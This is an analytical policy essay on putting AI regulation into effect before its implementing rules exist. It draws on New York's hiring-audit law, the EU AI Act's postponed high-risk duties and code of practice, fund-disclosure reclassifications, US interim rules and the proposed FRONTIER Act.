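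The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The 17 potential violations the Comptroller found were therefore at companies that had at least tried to comply. They do not indicate how many employers without published audits were breaking the law.

In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a poor defence, because non-compliance with this law leaves so little evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to check audits more carefully and to monitor whether employers renew them. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt, who report these refusals plainly, work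 for DCI Consulting, which produces many of these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. Pricing and subscriptions have also taken up much of the commissioner's first ten months, so it is too early to tell how much attention the department will give to employers' missing audits. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

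### How paper compliance becomes normal

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much of what employers had to do unclear. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to examine how they responded. Many created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. These could change how an organisation hired people, but it could also have them and carry on much as before.

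Edelman argued that this is likely when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. Personnel managers and lawyers then work out what compliance looks like, and other organisations copy them. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted the resulting compliance structures as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether the structures worked. Fund managers similarly turned categories in an EU disclosure law into marketing labels.

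Local Law 144 has all three features, and a small industry now interprets it. Groves and colleagues found auditors who disagreed about whether they could advise the companies they audited. They also found a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split. Some published audits report that a tool "passed", although the law sets no pass mark.

But the employers Edelman studied eagerly adopted symbols of compliance, while most New York employers published nothing. This is probably because an equal-opportunity policy helps a company defend itself in court, whereas an audit showing a ratio of 0.6 helps the person suing it. Where a document can only help the company that writes it, as a vaguely worded safety framework might help a frontier developer, companies are more likely to act like the employers Edelman studied.

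If the Model Testing Act's duty takes effect before the agency issues its rules, a court deciding what "adequately" means will look at what developers normally do. If most of them have settled on one easy test by then, that test may become the standard, and the agency will face an industry that has already built its procedures around it.

### Which explanation fits

No study has compared New York with a similar city that wrote its law differently, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributed. But the causes explain different parts of the evidence.

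| Explanation | What it explains | What it does not explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing rules | Confusion and delay in early 2023 | Why audits were still rare 19 months after the final rules |
| Narrow rules | Why so many employers say they are exempt, and why audits can omit so much | Why some employers pay for an audit and hide it |
| Employers decide whether they are covered | Why nobody can identify the violators | Poor audits from employers that accept they are covered |
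| Weak enforcement | Why defects went unnoticed and hiding an audit seemed safe | Why lawful exemptions are so easy to obtain |

Missing rules explain the least, because audits did not become common soon after the final rules arrived in April 2023. Those rules gave employers a clearer basis for avoiding an audit than the statute had. An employer whose software supplied a third of the decision could now cite the rule, where before it would have had to argue that this was not substantial assistance. The rules also permitted pooled data and set the median as the point of comparison. Much of the paper-only compliance therefore came from the rules themselves and continued after they were issued.

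The narrow definition would have done less damage if employers had been obliged to explain their exemptions. Even without a change in the law, the department could have asked for explanations. Wright and colleagues thought the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. From the evidence, I think unexplained exemptions were the biggest problem, closely followed by weak enforcement, because a broader definition would achieve little if employers could still ignore it without explanation.

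The law has had some effect. At least one employer stopped using these tools for New York jobs, and several auditors said their clients had begun to examine their software more carefully. One auditor described the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

### Making a duty checkable from outside

The most useful addition would be a compulsory statement from employers that consider themselves exempt. Every employer above a certain size would file either an audit or a signed statement each year. The statement would name any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, describe how the employer uses it, and explain why the law does not apply. Failing to file or making a false statement would be a violation.

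In the 2023 sample, 373 of the 391 employers had no visible audit, and the researchers could not tell whether any of them had broken the law. If statements had been compulsory, the researchers could have sorted the same employers into those with audits, those claiming an exemption and those in breach. The department could also have compared the claims to decide where to begin asking questions, for example if 40 employers named the same product and 38 said it barely affected their decisions.

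Small employers would resent the paperwork, but a size threshold would solve much of that problem. Employers would also soon copy standard wording. Even so, it is far easier to prove that a company misstated which product it bought than that it misjudged the product's influence on a decision.

A legislature could go further and define coverage by what the software does. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Employers A, B and C would then all need an audit. But this would remove employer B's present incentive to rely less on the software, and the law would also cover some tools that hardly matter.

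Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the authority before using a tool, and that the authority publish all audits in one place in a standard format. This would save researchers months of searching and stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as several did. They also want audits to show how missing data could change the results and to measure disparities across the whole range of scores. A register alone cannot reveal employers that never register, so the authority would still need to inspect a random sample of employers.

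Publishing an audit also has to be safer for an employer than hiding it. A statute could bar plaintiffs from using a published audit as evidence for six months while the employer fixes the problem. It could also double the fine for hiding an audit. Applicants would temporarily lose the use of some evidence, but under the present law they often never see it.

Several of these measures need no technical rules, so they could apply while the agency is still writing them. The Model Testing Act could require every company that releases a general-purpose model to report how much computation it used in training, whether it considers the model a frontier model, and which tests it ran. A developer could still choose weak tests or interpret "frontier" too narrowly, but it would have to report those choices in a signed document that the agency, competing developers and outside researchers could read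 before the rules were finished.

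## Postponing the duty until standards are ready

New York City let its hiring-software duty apply but put off enforcing it. In 2026 the European Union instead postponed duties under its AI Act, because the documents companies needed to comply were late. In March 2021, by contrast, it had let a disclosure law for investment funds apply before the law's technical standards, which did not apply until January 2023. Without those standards, fund managers had to sort their own products into legal categories, and many later reclassified them.

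### Late standards, guidelines and assessment bodies

The postponed duties cover "high-risk" AI systems. Providers of stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring were due to comply from 2 August 2026. For systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, the date was 2 August 2027.

| Support for companies | When it was due | Progress in 2026 |
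| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonised standards | 30 April 2025, then 31 August 2025, then the end of 2026 | The first took legal effect in October. In July most of the others were still in consultation or waiting for it |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission had released a draft by mid-June |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Late enough for legislators to give it as a reason for the postponement |
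| Independent assessment bodies | No single date, though countries could appoint them from August 2025 | Also late, so existing product-safety bodies received temporary powers |

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed. In its October briefing *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law firm Skadden already expected the April 2025 target to slip to the end of that year. The two organisations had told the Commission of "significant delays" a month before the briefing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, for standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline.

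Smith, a standards specialist, gives two reasons for the delay. The committee is one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, and it has to reach consensus. The Commission also wanted standards in areas where no good practice had been established.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the standards organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final formal vote. Even if the organisations met their target of the end of 2026, the standards would arrive months after the stand-alone duties began.

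When the vote is skipped, the committee addresses comments from the consultation only in the next version of the standard. A weakness spotted by a consumer group might therefore be corrected only after companies have built their systems around the first version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and they kept the consultations open to everyone.

The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission checks that it reflects the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission cited this standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, ten weeks after the original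 application date.

The remaining standards were much further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were in public consultation, and that drafts on bias and data quality would follow in September. The quality-management standard took about a year from the start of its consultation in autumn 2025 to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the standards on bias and data quality would take effect around September 2027, though skipping the vote could save some time.

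### A start date that depends on the Commission

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a movable start date as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it would issue a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for products. With or without the decision, they would begin no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. California's 2018 privacy amendment worked in much the same way.

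Parliament and Council kept only the two backstops. The law they adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), turns the backstops into fixed dates. The table compares the two designs, using invented dates for the Commission's confirmation.

| Commission confirms support | Stand-alone systems, movable date | Products, movable date | Fixed dates in the final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
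| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | The same |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The same |

Under the Commission's proposal, the start date could move but could not fall after a backstop. Parliament and Council made the backstops the fixed start dates, which gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed and removed the chance of an earlier start.

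In return, companies know when the duties begin. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), published two days after the proposal, criticised the uncertain timing because it could make the law more complex when the aim was to simplify it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, noted that the start depended on the Commission's decision rather than on the availability of standards. The proposal said that support for compliance "may include" standards, substitute specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, but did not say which of these would be enough. The Commission could have confirmed that support was adequate based on its guidelines alone, or waited for the last of the standards.

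A company would therefore have had to predict a political decision as well as the progress of a technical committee. The company might then have had only six months to finish its work.

### What each kind of date rewards

Companies send experts to the committees that write standards. Under a movable date, a company that dislikes the duties gains from a slow committee, because each month of delay can postpone its obligations by a month. The backstop limits this gain. If June 2027 had passed without a confirmation, further delay could not have postponed the stand-alone duties.

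A fixed date removes that reward. Companies that want the presumption of conformity by December 2027 have a reason to help finish the standards. CEN and CENELEC have missed two of the Commission's deadlines and still face no penalty for lateness. The Commission's formal request to them expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the duties begin, so the Commission may have to renew it for any standards still unfinished.

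The fixed date's main weakness is that the EU has already moved it once. If several important standards are missing in autumn 2027, companies may expect another postponement and lobby for it. To prevent this, the Regulation's preamble calls for the Commission to have the supporting documents ready "in due time", but the preamble only explains the law and does not impose duties. The Regulation also sets deadlines for some of the guidance. Guidance on combining the AI Act with product-safety law is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone duties apply.

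Both designs also create a cutoff that companies can exploit. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor that launches hiring software on 1 December 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without complying, while a rival that launches two days later must comply in full. The postponement therefore gave vendors of stand-alone systems 16 more months to launch products that may never have to comply. Many vendors will eventually lose the exemption because software changes often, but they will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

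The movable date had an advantage here, because a vendor could not have known the cutoff until six months before it. A legislature can deal with the problem more directly by ending the exemption for old systems after a few years, as the EU did for public authorities.

### Eight months under the old deadline

The Commission's proposal did not change the law, so for 250 days after its publication the stand-alone duties were still due to begin on 2 August 2026. In December 2025, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a guide by the Irish law firm William Fry, advised companies to keep preparing because nobody knew when the standards would be ready or whether the proposal would pass.

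The advice not to wait for the postponement was sound for most companies. Suppose a vendor of hiring software can prepare now for €300,000 but will have to spend another €100,000 adapting to the standards when they arrive. Waiting saves the €100,000 if the postponement passes, but if it fails, the vendor has to take its product off the market for several months and loses €1 million in sales. Waiting pays only if the vendor thinks the postponement is more than about 91% likely (10/11).

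The vendor may instead expect weak enforcement, keep selling without complying, and estimate the likely cost of being caught at only €100,000. Waiting then has the lower expected cost if the postponement is more likely than not. The months of uncertainty therefore favoured companies that expected weak enforcement.

Parliament and the Council reached a compromise in May 2026. The final text made mainly technical changes to it, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties were due to begin on 2 August. Unless they set another date, EU laws enter into force 20 days after publication. On that timetable, the postponement would have taken effect on 13 August, 11 days after the duties began. The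 legislators avoided this gap by having the Regulation enter into force on the third day after publication.

### The arguments over the delay

Industry had campaigned for a pause before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year delay. Their best argument was that companies would pay for compliance twice, first to act on a guess about what the duties required and then to adapt to the standards. The Commission estimated that its whole package of AI amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million. That figure covers much more than the postponement and leaves out the cost of harm that the duties might have prevented.

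The argument for postponement was strongest for the biometric systems that need an independent assessor when standards are missing. The assessors weren't ready either, so a provider with a new, safe system might have had no lawful way to sell it, as with the asset-backed bonds that nobody could issue in 2010. Most other stand-alone systems don't need an outside assessor. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring software, for example, could have assessed themselves in August 2026, though with more doubt about whether their methods were good enough.

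The Regulation's temporary powers help product makers rather than biometric providers. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. Those powers end in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin, so the bodies will need full designation under the AI Act to continue.

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, criticised the wider digital package as deregulation that mainly benefits large technology companies. The consumer case against the delay is that the duties protect people from known problems, such as biased data and unsupervised software, and are legally binding without standards. For example, software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, reminds its members in *New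 application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A better standard in 2028 would not help an applicant whom such software wrongly refused a loan in 2027.

Companies that prepared early also have reason to complain, because they spent money to meet the August 2026 date and must now compete for 16 months with rivals that spent nothing. Their work is still useful, since the amendments kept the main duties, and Cooley told clients not to "stand down on compliance planning". But companies that saw careful competitors lose out have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

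The Commission did not compare these costs. It wrote no impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But it could have compared the movable date it proposed with the fixed date that Parliament and Council later preferred. It could also have considered postponing only the duties that needed an assessment body or a technical measure of performance.

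A provider can claim that its system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register their systems in an EU database, which would have made empty compliance easier. Parliament and Council rejected that change and, according to Cooley, kept the requirement in a simpler form. New York's hiring-software law has no equivalent requirement.

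### Investment funds that classified themselves

The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) requires fund managers in the EU to explain how they take environmental and social matters into account. An "Article 8" fund promotes environmental or social characteristics, and an "Article 9" fund has sustainable investment as its objective. All other funds fall under Article 6. The law was meant to determine what a fund must disclose, but managers and investors soon treated Article 9 as a mark of quality and called such funds "dark green".

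The technical standards were to set out the content and layout of the disclosures. In October 2020 the Commission announced in a letter that they would be late and that the SFDR would still apply from 10 March 2021. It reasoned that the law's general principles applied with or without the standards, so companies had to comply with them in the meantime. The EU's financial supervisors recommended using the draft standards as a reference. The final standards applied from 1 January 2023, almost 22 months after the SFDR itself.

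Managers had to choose a category for each fund without knowing how much of an Article 9 fund had to consist of sustainable investments. For example, a manager with 70% of a fund in wind-power companies and 30% in ordinary shares could reasonably have called it an Article 9 fund in March 2021. In July 2021, the Commission stated that Article 9 funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from assets such as cash and hedges, and the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, repeated this in 2022. The fund then belonged in Article 8, even though its holdings had not changed.

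Funds changed their SFDR status on a large scale. *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months*, by the fund analysis company Morningstar, quotes the asset manager NN Investment Partners on its own changes in 2022. NN said that the clarification "was not in place" when it first classified its funds, and that it had not changed how it invested.

Most of the moves out of Article 9 came just before the standards applied. Morningstar data cited by EFAMA, the fund industry's association, show that 41 funds moved from Article 9 to Article 8 in the third quarter of 2022 and 307 in the fourth. The 307 funds held €175 billion, or 40% of the Article 9 category, according to Investment Officer. Morningstar's *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates* puts their assets at €170.1 billion and reports another €99 billion for January 2023. Delano reported that only 20 funds moved from Article 8 to Article 9 in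 the fourth quarter.

Investors put €4 billion of new money into Article 9 funds in the first quarter of 2023, the lowest figure since the SFDR began, according to *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q1 2023* (2023), another Morningstar report. It attributes the fall largely to the reclassifications. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because money going into a reclassified fund now counts towards Article 8, where inflows more than doubled to €25.4 billion. By the third quarter, new money for Article 9 funds had fallen to €1.4 billion, which *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023* attributes to the economy as well as regulation.

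A downgrade does not prove that a fund had misled anyone. Global Trading's *Asset managers downgrade EU green funds* links the downgrades to tougher disclosure rules that began that January, so some managers were probably being cautious. Investment Officer found that managers were still unsure after the downgrades whether their funds qualified. In April 2023 the Commission confirmed that managers could use their own methods to decide what counts as a sustainable investment, and that certain climate-index funds qualified automatically. Some funds that had left Article 9 may therefore have been entitled to stay.

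The technical standards alone could not have resolved managers' uncertainty about whether a fund belonged in Article 9, because they explained how to disclose. In November 2025, almost five years after the duty began, the Commission proposed replacing both categories with new ones that have minimum criteria.

### What the two choices suggest for AI

Applying the SFDR early helped regulators, because managers began publishing information in 2021 and their mistakes showed which definitions had failed. But it hurt investors who had chosen funds by category, because 40% of the money in the category they relied on then left it within one quarter. By postponing the AI duties, the EU avoided similar false starts, but until December 2027 it will learn much less about how companies interpret the law.

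If the Commission has to choose, the comparison supports finishing the guidelines on which systems are high-risk before the remaining standards. A company can improve a weak risk-management process later, but it may have no such process if it wrongly decides that its system is not high-risk.

Starting a duty before its standards are ready is safer in finance than in AI. A manager can correct a fund's category by rewriting documents, whereas an AI provider may have to collect new data or redesign a finished product. The SFDR sets no fines of its own, and funds did not need certificates from assessment bodies that had yet to be set up. Fund managers were already licensed and supervised, while many AI providers have never dealt with a regulator.

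Public information made the funds' mistakes visible. Morningstar could read the category of 98.2% of the relevant funds from their prospectuses for *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023). The AI Act's risk-management files are not public. If its duties had applied in August 2026 and half the providers had misread them, nobody outside the companies and the authorities could have counted the errors. Regulators would learn little from an early start for AI duties unless companies also had to publish or file their interpretations.

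Harm from AI, however, can be harder to undo. An investor can sell a fund that loses its dark-green status, but someone rejected by faulty hiring software in 2027 may never learn of the error. That is a reason to start the simpler duties early even if companies will make mistakes.

I think that the EU was right to postpone the duties for biometric systems that had no assessors, but that it postponed too much for the rest. The Commission's proposal and the final law both postpone nearly all the high-risk duties together, so the slowest standards delay duties that companies could already perform. The EU could instead have started each duty six months after the Commission cited the standard for it, or in December 2027 at the latest. The quality-management duty for stand-alone systems would then begin on 14 April 2027, almost eight months earlier than it will now.

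Companies would dislike having several dates, and the duties overlap, since a quality-management system has to include risk management. The EU could reduce the overlap by grouping related duties under two or three dates. It could also have kept August 2026 for a basic version of the risk-management duty that doesn't need a harmonised standard. Each provider of hiring or credit-scoring software would have had to write down the main risks of its system, what it had done about them and who was responsible, and send the document to the authority on request.

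## Interim codes, guidance and emergency rules

The EU postponed some AI duties whose supporting documents were late, but for general-purpose models it kept the original date of 2 August 2025 and relied on a voluntary code of practice to explain the duties. The code came out ten weeks late, but before the duties applied. A code is one of several instruments that can fill a gap in the rules faster than ordinary rulemaking.

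| Instrument | Time needed | Legal force | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim final rule | Weeks or months | The same as an ordinary rule | A court may cancel it if the agency had no good reason to hurry |
| Guidance | Weeks or months | None on companies | The authority can withdraw it, and courts need not follow it |
| Existing standard adopted by reference | Weeks, if the statute allows it | Binding | It may fit badly and go out of date |
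| Order to one company | Days | Binding on that company | Other companies learn little from it |
| Code of practice | Just over nine months in the EU | Voluntary, but helps a company prove compliance | Companies can refuse to sign |

### Rules first, comments later

American agencies may skip notice and comment if they have "good cause", meaning the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". An agency with good cause often issues an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments and decides what to change. A separate statute allowed the mental health parity rules of February 2010 to be issued as interim final rules. The final version followed in November 2013.

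Courts check whether the agency really had to hurry. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an interim rule requiring many health workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19, because the government wanted it in place before winter. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit cancelled an interim rule because only one company, the engine maker Navistar, faced an emergency. Navistar had chosen a technology that could not meet a new pollution limit, and it was running out of the credits that let it keep selling engines. The EPA's rule allowed it to pay a penalty per engine instead, and competitors that had spent money to meet the limit sued.

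An agency that has missed its deadline has a similar problem, because it caused the urgency itself. In *New Jersey v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that a statutory deadline did not excuse the EPA from taking comments. The court was more lenient in *Methodist Hospital of Sacramento v. Shalala* (1994), but Congress had allowed less than five months for an overhaul of hospital payments and had asked for interim rules. The Model Testing Act gives its agency a year. If the agency issued an interim rule in month 17, a developer could argue that it had started too late.

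A legislature can prevent that argument by authorising interim rules in the statute. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim security rules for high-risk chemical plants, and the department published them in April 2007. But it was not ready to apply them, and more than four years later an internal review found that it had not approved any plant's security plan.

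Interim rules can also last much longer than intended, because an agency with a working rule has less reason to finish the final one. Government auditors who studied major rules issued without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010 found that agencies often asked for comments afterwards, but in about a third of those cases never responded to them. A statute could make each interim rule expire after 18 months unless the agency has answered the comments. It would also need a fallback, such as the default terms proposed earlier for the Model Testing Act, to prevent another period without implementing rules if the interim rule expired.

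### Guidance and borrowed standards

In the United States, agencies can issue guidance without a comment period because it does not bind companies. If an agency treats its guidance as binding, a court can set the guidance aside, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) with a document on monitoring factory emissions. The agency therefore has to allow other ways of complying. Guidance can still help before the implementing rules are in place, since many companies would be glad to have one method that the authority has said it will accept.

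An agency can get binding rules almost as quickly by adopting existing standards. The statute that governs OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, allowed it to do this without taking public comments, and OSHA adopted thousands of industry and government standards in May 1971, a month after the statute took effect. Industry bodies had written many of these as voluntary advice, but they now bound employers on matters such as the shape of toilet seats. OSHA revoked more than 900 provisions in 1978.

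Outdated standards were harder to remove than silly ones. Most of OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air still date from 1971. The agency tried to update hundreds of them together in 1989, but the Eleventh Circuit struck down the update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. An AI agency that borrowed a test suite such as METR's would face the same problem much sooner.

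### An order to one company

An authority that cannot write a general rule in time can still give an order to one company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers had found that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Export law lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by "informing" it, without rulemaking.

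The letter came in the same month as Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary national-security assessments for frontier developers and, as Mills notes, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. A developer reading the order would not have expected to need a licence. Even supporters of tougher rules thought the method was a poor fit. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, which announced a bill to require a way of shutting down dangerous models, Rep. Lieu's office complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's systems.

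An order is useful when one model is dangerous now. It is a bad way to guide the rest of the industry unless the authority publishes its reasons in enough detail for other developers to compare their own safeguards. The authority may not want to publish that much if the detail would also help people bypass those safeguards.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Free, open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used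 more than 10^25 operations.

These duties are self-executing, but "assess and reduce systemic risks" leaves much unclear for providers. The Act therefore required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the Act allowed but did not require the Commission to write common rules itself.

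Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and drew on comments from more than 1,000 participants. They published three drafts before the final code appeared on 10 July 2025. The Commission published its other documents even closer to the application date.

| Document | Published | Days before the duties applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code of practice | 10 July 2025 (due 2 May) | 23, instead of 92 |
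| Guidelines on who is covered | 18 July 2025 | 15 |
| Template for the summary of training data | 24 July 2025 | 9 |
| Commission's opinion that the code was adequate | 1 August 2025 | 1 |

The guidelines set out when a company counts as a provider, which the code could not do. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission said it would base its enforcement on them.

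The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it will manage risk, then assesses four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gives the AI Office a report on each model before release. It must also send a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A provider that follows the code could still have a weak programme for testing weapons risks, but it would know which questions the AI Office will ask.

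### What a signature is worth

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office will mainly check whether the company follows it. The Commission may also count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must prove by other means that it meets them. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information.

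Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, because it is not a harmonised standard. A signatory that follows every measure therefore has good evidence of compliance but no guarantee of it.

The Commission also promised signatories some leniency in the first year. If a signatory did not fully implement the code immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up, rather than accuse it of breaking its commitments. The Commission gave up little by promising this, because it could not yet fine anyone. The promise mattered more for later enforcement, because a signatory could admit to unfinished work in its first year with less fear that the admission would lead to a case.

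About two dozen companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite its public concern that the code might slow approvals or expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It called other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach.

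Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some merit, because the code is far more detailed than the Act, and a company may think it can comply with the Act by doing less. That is also why the code is voluntary. The first complaint is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act's general wording, and it knows less than a signatory about what the AI Office will accept.

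The voluntary code filled the gap here mainly because binding duties backed it. Meta could reject the code but still had to assess systemic risk, so refusing had consequences. It also helped that only a few companies make the most capable models. If a code covered the thousands of employers that use hiring software, an authority would have far more refusals to follow up.

The first year's leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Instead of starting with a fine, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding documents, or ask the provider to reduce a risk. If the provider offers commitments that solve the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Much of this can happen without a public announcement, so the number of fines would be a poor measure of the first months of enforcement. Outsiders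 could learn from those months only if the AI Office published common faults in the frameworks and model reports it receives, though it would not necessarily have to name the companies.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require on the first day

Three bills to regulate frontier AI are before the US Congress or in draft. All three would place a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in how much of each bill would apply before that regulator issued any rules or guidance.

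The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that going from draft to bill took only seven weeks. Trahan released a revised version in November. The timetable below comes from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and counts from the day the bill becomes law.

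| Duty | When it starts | What it needs from the government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Day 1 | Nothing |
| Tell law enforcement within 24 hours of an incident that threatens lives | Day 1 | Nothing |
| Report other serious incidents within 72 hours | Day 1, on paper | A reporting channel, due in month 6 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit | Month 12 | Nothing, though rules are due in month 6 |
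| Register before developing or operating a frontier model | Month 12 | A form and a fee |
| Hire a licensed verifier | 12 months after the first suitable licence | Licensing rules, due in month 6, and then a licence |

From the start, therefore, a developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for releasing a new model without a report. But the report would not contain much in the first year, because it must describe the risk assessments carried out under the developer's safety framework, and developers need not have a framework until month 12. A developer without one could publish the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and leave the part on catastrophic risk nearly empty.

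The framework duty is better designed. The bill lists nine subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model and protects it from theft. One is how the developer uses "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, so the bill would draw on existing standards without tying the duty to a particular edition. The rules are supposed to add minimum requirements within 180 days, far less time than an ordinary rulemaking takes. If they took 18 months, the framework duty would apply for six months without them, but a court could still check whether a framework covered the nine subjects.

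The registration duty could halt a market by accident. From month 12, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement in the regulator's prescribed form and paid its fee. If the regulator had not set the form or the fee by then, a developer would have no clear way to comply, much like the bond issuers in 2010 that could not obtain a rating agency's consent. A judge would probably not punish a developer that had sent the required information by letter. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing developers to file by letter until the form is ready.

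Independent verification has the opposite weakness. It covers only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Their duty starts a year after the regulator first licenses a verifier with the capacity to take on work. Even if the regulator issued the rules on time and granted a licence the same day, nobody would need a verifier before month 18. If it never granted one, the duty would never begin, whereas the EU's abandoned proposal for a movable start date had a backstop.

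The regulator would be new, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set it up. The bill's definitions provide for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary "shall" appoint, but give no date for the appointment. The Under Secretary would have to finish the framework rules, the licensing rules and the criteria for modified models, all within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

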